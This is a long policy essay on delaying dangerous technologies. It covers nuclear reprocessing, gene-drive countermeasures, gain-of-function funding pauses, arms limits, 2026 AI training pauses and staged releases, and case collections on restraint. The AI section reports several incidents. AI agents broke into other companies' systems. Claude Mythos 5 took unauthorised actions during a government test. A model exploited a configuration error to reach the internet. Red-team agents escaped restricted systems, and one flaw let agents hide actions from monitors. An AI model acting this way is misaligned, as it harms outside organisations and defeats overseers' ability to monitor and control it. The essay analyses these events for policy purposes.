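In 1981 President Ronald Reagan lifted the order deferring reprocessing, but no commercial plant has opened in the United States since. Uranium had turned out to be plentiful and cheap, so power companies had no reason to pay for plutonium. Low uranium prices eventually hurt reprocessing abroad too, and Britain closed its newer plant in 2018 when its foreign business ran out. It is hard to say how much Carter's example contributed, because economics would probably have stopped most American plants anyway.

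### A countermeasure before the release

None of these limits was designed to allow time to build a protective technology. The American Safe Genes programme was closer to that idea. It dealt with gene drives, which are genetic changes that pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. A drive can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals, so it could be used against mosquitoes that carry malaria, but it might also spread to places where nobody agreed to it.

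In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced $65 million over four years for seven teams to find ways to control gene editing in living things, block unwanted editing, and remove engineered genes from a population. Some teams worked on gene drives and defences against them at the same time. This gave the people who best understood the danger a reason to work on the remedy, but it also meant that money for protection advanced the technology itself.

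The programme produced useful laboratory tools. One team identified small molecules that inhibit Cas9, the protein that cuts DNA in many gene drives. Others developed drives in separate parts that cannot all spread together, so the effect should fade after some generations. In a "daisy chain", for example, each part helps the next one spread but cannot spread by itself, so the chain loses its parts one after another. Researchers at Imperial College London reported in 2021 that mosquitoes carrying a gene that blocks Cas9 stopped a drive from destroying caged populations.

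Nobody has tested these countermeasures against a drive in the wild, and cage experiments are weak evidence of how they would work across a continent. A blocking gene also has to reach the affected animals, and it leaves an engineered gene in the population. Drives designed to fade protect people only if the developer chooses to use them, a weakness chi 1776 shared. Still, work on countermeasures began before anyone had released an engineered drive, and no moratorium was needed to give it time because the drives were developing slowly.

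### Paying for dangerous virus research

The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, less than two years after the influenza researchers ended theirs. That summer, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox at NIH. The White House then stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily.

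The pause first affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, some of which concerned animal models or surveillance. The rest had to wait for a policy on how to judge such work. An advisory board's work and a commissioned study of risks and benefits lasted until 2016. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a review system.

Under that system, a committee examined proposals likely to create a more dangerous version of a virus that could cause a pandemic. The benefits had to justify the risks, and the proposal could go ahead only if no safer method would answer the same question equally well. This requirement could change the order of research, since a scientist might have to try a harmless virus or a computer model first. But the committee saw only the proposals the funding agency sent it, a handful in its first years. Critics thought the agency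 was interpreting the definition too narrowly, while many virologists feared that a broader one would obstruct ordinary work on vaccines.

A wider policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Donald Trump signed an order to replace it the day before. The order covered dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a microbe more harmful abilities. It ended federal funding for this research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended funding within the United States until a new policy was ready. The order allowed 120 days to write that policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one.

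The government can easily enforce these rules against a university that depends on grants, because it can withhold the money. It can't do this to a private company or a foreign laboratory with its own funds, and the 2025 order asked officials to propose ways to cover research done without federal money. In both pauses, work could resume once officials had written new rules, even without any new safeguard.

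### What kept a limit in force

A limit is easiest to keep when each side would choose it even if the other cheated. The United States would have given up biological weapons under Nixon, and retreated from reprocessing once uranium was cheap, whatever other countries did, so neither decision needed inspectors. With the hydrogen bomb, each government feared being the only one without it, so each wanted strong evidence about the other before stopping.

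Governments can disagree about a weapon's military value, however, and their judgements can change. Soviet planners saw uses for biological weapons that American planners had dismissed, and Bush saw a use for missile defence that Nixon had been willing to give up. If a government accepts a limit only because a weapon performs poorly, the limit is likely to weaken as engineers improve the weapon.

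Verification worked best when negotiators limited something a rival could see from outside. A large radar or an explosion in the air can be seen from a distance, but checking a uranium mine or a fermenter may require a visit. This is why the test ban proposed in 1952 was more practical than the plan of 1946, although it would have restricted less. It would have left both countries free to do research and stopped them at the one step they could not hide. But limiting a visible step helps only if that step comes before the danger, so the same treaty would give no warning if a laboratory could complete a weapon without a detectable test.

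A substitute makes restraint easier, but more so for some countries than for others. Nuclear weapons replaced biological weapons for the United States, but they could not do so for a country that had no nuclear weapons. Cheap uranium satisfied American power companies sooner than it satisfied France or Japan, which worried about relying on imports. A government that wants others to follow its example may therefore have to supply them with the substitute, as Carter tried to do with enriched uranium.

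These cases are too few and too different to show how much each condition matters. Several conditions were present together in the treaty on missile defence. The radars were visible, the technology was weak, and building more warheads was a cheaper alternative. That alternative kept the treaty attractive but also made the world's arsenals larger.

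## Pauses and staged releases by AI companies

An AI company can delay its own system without a treaty or a law, because it controls the unfinished model and the computers that train it. It also bears the losses from waiting, while its competitors may continue developing theirs.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, but the letter gave no test for deciding when that work was finished. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. No leading company adopted the pause.

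Anthropic also promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, stopping alone seemed pointless while other companies were "blazing ahead".

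*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an EA Forum post about the change, describes how the policy can be useful even without firm promises, because regulators can more easily require a safeguard that many companies have already adopted voluntarily. This reasoning applies better to routine safeguards, such as testing a model before release, than to a promise to pause, because companies pause so rarely that regulators have little established practice to copy.

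### Pauses after AI agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks, had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's rules. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also stopped its most capable models from doing research work that could run code or reach the internet, then checked jobs individually before letting them resume.

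When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while researchers used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the new safeguards. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that its standards for monitoring, security and alignment (making a system behave as its developers intend) "must stay ahead of those risks". One new safeguard monitors a model's activity and raises alerts. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI therefore delayed AI so that a safeguard could come first, but the safeguard protected against OpenAI's own models,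 and OpenAI decided when the safeguard was good enough.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it too had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, links the pause to two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government security test. Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where it tests models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave each reassigned team security criteria to meet.

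OpenAI and Anthropic each paused in response to incidents involving their own models, so although Anthropic's pause became public after OpenAI's, it is not good evidence that one company will stop because another has. Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, and no industry-wide halt followed. Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which suggests it did not expect separate pauses to be enough.

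OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research systems, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws they had used, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

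Those experiments found real weaknesses, which makes the September pause more convincing than a simple wait, but OpenAI designed the test and judged the result. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). With recombinant DNA, by contrast, NIH had to certify a weakened host before laboratories could use it for the riskier experiments.

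During the same pause, OpenAI held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. News broke on 28 September that it had halted the rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Outsiders cannot check that judgement as they could check a published threshold. The stated reason was also the model's own behaviour, rather than a need to give society time to prepare for a sound product.

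### Giving defenders the first turn

A company can also release a system in stages. If it first gives a model that finds software flaws to the people who maintain the software, they can fix those flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The defensive use of a single technology then comes before its offensive use. This avoids the difficulty Drexler saw with assemblers, where someone had to invent a separate safeguard first.

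In April 2026, Anthropic judged an early version of Mythos too dangerous for the public and limited it to a programme of around forty companies, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic said the model could find thousands of unrepaired flaws in every major operating system and browser. Limiting access this way would naturally give defenders a head start, since companies in the programme could look for flaws in their own software. But the stated reason in that account is the danger of public access, and a company might withhold a dangerous model without any plan for what defenders should do in the meantime.

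In September OpenAI likewise said it would limit the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The two rivals adopted similar restrictions within half a year, although neither had stopped developing the models. Companies can accept a staged release more easily than a pause because they can still sell the model's other capabilities, as with Claude Fable 5, the filtered public version of Mythos 5. The Next Web notes that the people best placed to warn about advanced AI also stand to make enormous sums from it.

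The head start from a staged release is fragile. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, through a contractor's access to an outside supplier. A rival can also end the head start by releasing an equally capable model without the same limits. Even if neither happens, the head start helps little unless software owners install the repairs in time.

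Restricting customers' access to a model also does nothing about how it behaves inside the company. The agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during the companies' own tests and training. The safeguard against that danger has to exist before training or internal use begins.

### Plans for a slower pace

The pauses changed what AI companies were willing to say in public. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and the industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most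 powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. The endorsements did not bind any of them to a date or a limit.

Employees of AI companies asked for government action in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their main worry was automated AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but find it less clear how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. They propose that the government define in advance the point at which automated research becomes too risky. If companies passed that point, the government would encourage them to move researchers and computers from the riskiest work to safety, to society's defences,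 or to spreading the uses of existing AI. This would be differential technological development inside a company, because moving staff and computers would slow the riskiest work and speed up the work they moved to.

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, wants a far longer delay. Its plan would postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would advance slowly under close outside scrutiny. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, would have the companies reveal everything except the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The group does not expect anyone to prevent superintelligence permanently. It hopes to spread the most dangerous period of development over about a decade instead of a year,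 which would give governments more time to respond to each problem.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, focuses more on what to build first. It argues that the order in which AI's abilities appear may matter as much as which ones appear, and that modest interventions could bring defensive abilities ahead of offensive ones. AI progresses fastest where data are plentiful, computers can check answers, and people can use the results quickly. A government that understands this can predict which dangers will come early and speed up defences, for example by releasing scientific data that AI developers lack.

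IFP recommends different policies for different dangers. In computer security, defenders can quickly use the same abilities as attackers, so speeding up defence may be enough. In parts of biology, attack seems easier, and new protective equipment or vaccines would probably spread more slowly than the worst pandemics. IFP would therefore develop those defences and also restrict dangerous tools, above all by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers.

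It also warns against building some defences too soon. Engineers can prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, but doing this for all critical software would be extremely expensive today. Better AI might soon make it cheap. Until then, a government could fix its slow purchasing rules and watch for when such proofs become affordable. For biology, a sign of dangerous ability in an unreleased model could trigger stockpiling of protective equipment and testing of sewage for new pathogens. IFP calls the time between such a warning and the ability becoming widespread an "adaptation buffer". Staged release would lengthen that buffer, but only if somebody outside the company learned of the warning and acted on it.

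IFP's main precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce a COVID vaccine in nine months. It shows how fast a government can develop a defence when it tries. But the programme began after the pandemic had started, so it is weaker evidence that governments will spend as freely on a danger that has not yet arrived.

### From the White House accord to the November delay

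On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, make an internal team responsible for the safeguards, work with an independent evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that the accord is voluntary and neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a method of testing. Its four layers of oversight also do not set a level of ability at which a company must wait.

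Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but objected that the laboratories were giving evaluators less access than they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

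The clearest change after the accord came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The delay is to last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow.

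Unlike the summer pauses, this delay did not follow an incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called it a proactive step. It came nine months after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, so the company evidently did not need that promise to accept a short delay. The promise would have mattered more in a long delay, when rivals were gaining ground and the company most wanted to resume.

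If safety research reduced the danger by 10 percent a year, as in some of the earlier calculations, a six-week delay would lower a step risk of 10 percent only to about 9.9 percent. To make much difference, the delay has to reduce the risk faster than that, and moving so many people to safety work may do so. Anthropic says it has repaired more than 18,000 internal security problems, but that count does not show how many serious ones remain.

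Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after it trains any model that advances the state of the art. During this period, staff may use the model for safety and security research but not to improve the abilities of its successors. This puts defence first on a small scale, within the company's own research. Amodei would eventually like the law to require 60 to 90 days and to let regulators extend the period. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also wants regulators to be able to block training or release when a model's abilities pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety. An expert agency would set the thresholds.

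OpenAI responded within hours by proposing common rules rather than matching Anthropic's delay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but before passing each limit they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. To track progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. A shared limit would need a measure that all the companies accept and cannot easily manipulate.

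### Foreign rivals and lost benefits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument from foreign rivalry is strongest against a pause by one country. If American companies stop for a year and Chinese companies do not, the United States loses a year of its lead, and the same technology may come from developers with weaker safeguards. But a country with a large enough lead can delay briefly and stay ahead. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough for more caution than Amodei proposes, and asks him to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. Fist and colleagues recommend extending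 the lead with export controls, partly to buy time for managing risks. A country can therefore plan to slow both its rival and itself, though export controls may make the rival less willing to sign an agreement.

An agreement would also need inspections to check compliance. Fist and colleagues describe possible methods, such as chips that report what kind of program they are running, spot checks on calculations, and power meters that reveal how a data centre is being used. None is ready, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. The AI Futures Project's plan depends on such tools, so funding them now would be useful even to people who have not decided whether a slowdown is wise.

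Companies face a similar problem at home, because competitors who agree to slow down may break cartel laws. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, UA.News reports. A law would remove that doubt, but critics suspect that the leading companies would write it to protect themselves. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also rejects a slowdown, but his company sells the chips that AI developers need. These interests are good reasons to have independent people set the thresholds, but they do not show whether a slower pace would be safer.

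Delay also deprives people of the benefits of better AI. IFP cites an estimate by the grant-maker Jacob Trefethen that a set of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and for tuberculosis in adults, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. If a six-week delay in AI postponed all of them by six weeks, about 415,000 more people would die. The actual toll of Anthropic's delay is probably far lower, because existing models remain available and new medicines must also go through trials, approval and manufacture, which IFP itself describes as slow.

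This objection is much more serious for a delay until 2040. Its force depends on how many of the benefits require superintelligence rather than wider use of weaker systems. Fist and colleagues want any slowdown to leave the spread of existing AI unchanged, or even speed it up, so that people lose as little as possible while they wait. They are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulated badly.

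## Comparisons across many restricted technologies

The AI companies' pauses lasted weeks, while a delay until 2040 would have to last more than a decade. Individual histories show that people have sometimes held a technology back for that long, but finding out how often takes a large collection of cases. Two projects have begun to assemble one.

### Temptations that somebody resisted

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, counts a case only if someone had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops an unprofitable product doesn't qualify. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons would also fit these criteria poorly, because he thought the United States was better off without them.

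By 2023 AI Impacts had investigated three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, its list of cases, includes eleven more as plausible but not investigated, among them nanotechnology and human genetic engineering. The list includes no cases that the group examined and rejected. But the three it investigated each pass the test only partly.

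Countries have made different choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from it. Italy closed its four plants by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster, and 94 percent of voters rejected a plan for new ones in 2011. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident that year. AI Impacts' study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants cost $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion a year.

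The American case is weaker. Safety rules multiplied, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts estimates that under better rules the country could save $16 billion a year by moving a fifth of its electricity from coal to nuclear power. But the direct saving almost disappears if nuclear power replaces natural gas, and American power companies have already replaced much of their coal with gas. The voters' motives also weaken the Italian case, because Italians who voted against reactors might have had to live near them, so many were presumably protecting themselves.

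The project's geoengineering study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), considers putting sunlight-reflecting particles in the upper atmosphere. It estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No single country would receive all of that benefit, but a large one might gain about $10 billion a year, enough to pass the test. Coastal cities were hardly tempted, since levees would protect them for a similar price or less. Oil companies had little to gain and might have faced a public backlash.

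Restraint on solar geoengineering began with research. Before 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Even so, neither of the two outdoor experiments attempted between 2010 and early 2023 went ahead, partly because environmental groups opposed them. Governments are unwilling to use solar geoengineering without such experiments, while opponents reject the experiments because nobody has shown that it is safe. Most of the benefit is also decades away, which may explain why no government has deployed it, but not why so few have paid for research.

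In a challenge trial, doctors give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then expose them to the disease. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) counts challenge trials as a temptation that researchers have only partly resisted, because they have run them for dozens of diseases. The trials take about two months, compared with four for the final trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID vaccines. But the ethics boards that approve them get blamed if a volunteer dies and get little credit if a vaccine arrives sooner.

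AI Impacts estimates that having the vaccines two months earlier would have saved between 20,000 and 110,000 American lives, depending on the method of calculation. This assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020, about six months after scientists identified the virus. But AI Impacts gives eight months as the fastest possible preparation, so the true number is probably lower. Caution in this case slowed a protective technology, which shows that a society that is good at restraint will not necessarily restrain the right technologies.

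According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the main reason to question all three cases is that nobody knows who could have captured the value, so the real incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

### Delays of every kind

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, collected cases much more broadly. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, whatever the reason. Elsewhere he listed about 160 candidates and said many needed much more investigation.

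Some of these delays involved no decision to hold back. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. For centuries, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills because people mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. In other cases, officials chose to hold back. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Nobody built Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

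The reasons for restraint varied. Sometimes officials thought a project too expensive, unworkable or unnecessary, and sometimes a government fell or departments fought each other. Maas finds only a few cases in which people seem to have held back out of real concern about risks, treaties, their country's reputation or public opinion. He still thinks that states and companies have shown more restraint than one would expect from their rational interests.

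It is hard to judge whether people gave up a technology they wanted without knowing what their interests were. A 10-gigaton bomb would have had few military uses that smaller bombs could not serve. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries' short range is at least as good an explanation. Cases like these show that a technology can go unused for a long time, but they are poor evidence that people will give up something they badly want.

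Sandberg compares bans that worked with bans that did not. American export controls failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because computer code is easy to copy. Decades of drug enforcement have greatly reduced scientific research on banned drugs, but people still make and use them widely. States had more success when they agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before anyone had used them in battle. Bans on human reproductive cloning also seem to have held, but mainly because hardly anyone wants it.

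Sandberg concludes from such cases that a ban can work if the technology needs large, visible facilities, if few people want it, or if a single authority can set and enforce the rule. Maas adds that developers have found it easier to stop when the work was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way. AI does not meet this condition, because companies already sell AI products.

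None of the bans Sandberg examined was fully effective. AI Impacts warns that restrictions as effective as those on nuclear power might be inadequate for AI, because a single powerful system could endanger the whole world. Bostrom saw the same problem with bans on replicators.

### How much a funding limit slowed stem-cell research

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates how much one American policy slowed researchers down, which a list of cases does not measure. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but researchers had to destroy embryos to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing lines of these cells, but not on new ones. Researchers could still use private or state money for either.

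To estimate what would have happened without the policy, Furman and colleagues compared stem-cell research with RNA interference, a similar field that the policy did not affect and a breakthrough in biology from the same period. They took important papers in both fields from before the policy and counted how many later papers cited them, in the United States and elsewhere. As a simplified, invented example, suppose the number of American papers citing the RNA papers doubled, while the number citing the stem-cell papers grew by only a quarter. If the two numbers would otherwise have grown at the same rate, American stem-cell research by this measure was 37.5 percent below its expected level.

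The actual estimate was a shortfall of 35 to 40 percent. Most of it fell between 2001 and 2003, and American research then recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely, and those who worked with foreign partners lost less than others. Furman and colleagues think elite universities found other sources of money and that foreign partners gave Americans access to countries with fewer restrictions. State funding came too late to start the recovery, because the first state to fund projects, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005.

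*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, a commentary in The Scientist, argues that the policy increased stem-cell funding worldwide by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to contribute. This could be true even though American research fell behind at first, because new funders take time to organise. The federal government had never funded this research before 2001, so the shortfall is measured against what scientists would probably have done under a more generous policy, not against earlier federal support.

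The study compares the United States with other countries, so it cannot show how much the policy delayed the field worldwide. If foreign laboratories took over some of the work, the world lost less research than the United States did. Citation counts also miss any new line of research that does not build on the earlier papers. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to delay a dangerous technology by withholding one government's money, because elite laboratories, which would probably develop such a technology first, escaped the limit most easily.

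### Testing the completion conjecture

The flying shuttle and the sawmill fit Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, since both eventually arrived after very long delays. Italy's rejection of nuclear power doesn't test the conjecture, because the capability exists and Italians have chosen not to use it.

A true counterexample would be an important capability that nobody ever obtains even though science continues. No historical record can establish that. Teller's bomb has gone unbuilt for decades, but a defender of the conjecture could reply that it was never important, or that any country with hydrogen bombs already has the basic capability. The conjecture is too vague for these cases to confirm or refute it.

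The theoretical arguments are also inconclusive. *Are technologies inevitable*, a post on the Progress Forum, sets out both sides. Inventors combine existing technologies, so the number of possible inventions is enormous, and people have explored only a small fraction of them. An invention that gets an early lead attracts more investment, which may leave its alternatives undeveloped. But perhaps only a few possible inventions are useful, and people could discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. In that case, inventors would probably reach the important capabilities eventually, whatever they tried first.

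Restrictions can change the order in which two technologies arrive even if the conjecture is true. Suppose nanotechnology would arrive in 15 years and a defence against it in 25. Delaying nanotechnology by more than ten years would put the defence first, even if nanotechnology were certain to arrive eventually. If the restrictions also slowed the defence by four years, the delay would have to exceed 14 years.

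By AI Impacts' dates, the taboo on papers about geoengineering ended 32 years after the technology was first proposed in 1974. A delay that long would be enough in this example, but the few years that American stem-cell research lagged would not. Limits on use can also slow a technology's development for longer than intended. Until about 1970, reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then reduced construction, which gave companies fewer chances to learn from building reactors. But a delay can also end abruptly, as the taboo on geoengineering papers did after one prominent scientist broke it.

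### Missing cases and missing pairs

Nobody can calculate from these collections how often restraint succeeds. Maas thinks his survey may undercount restraint because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while plans that nobody carried out survive as footnotes or leave no public record. He adds that historians may assume an abandoned technology could never have worked.

Secrecy produces the opposite error. A researcher who made such a list in 1985 might well have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, when it was secretly still developing them. Such lists can also overstate the sacrifice, because many of the technologies had little commercial or military value. Some famous examples may hardly have happened. Sandberg notes that there is scant evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing, which supposedly lasted three centuries.

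AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature for promising examples. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but measuring how common it is also requires a matching list of failures. A better test would be to list technologies that people considered both valuable and dangerous at some past date, say 1950, and find out what happened to each. The researchers would also have to decide whether to count nuclear power as one case or as a separate case for each country.

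None of AI Impacts' three cases, and none of the examples in Maas's essay, clearly involves two dangerous technologies that each reduce the other's danger. Nuclear power and geoengineering come closest, because both could limit climate change. More nuclear power would lower emissions, so countries would need less geoengineering and face less risk from it. But geoengineering would not make reactors safer, and no government delayed one so that the other could come first.

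These cases are therefore evidence about how long people can delay a technology, but not about whether they can choose a good order and keep to it. Choosing an order may be harder than imposing an ordinary ban, because supporters of the delayed technology could truthfully say that it would protect people. However, supporters of nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials could all make that argument, and it did not prevent the delays.
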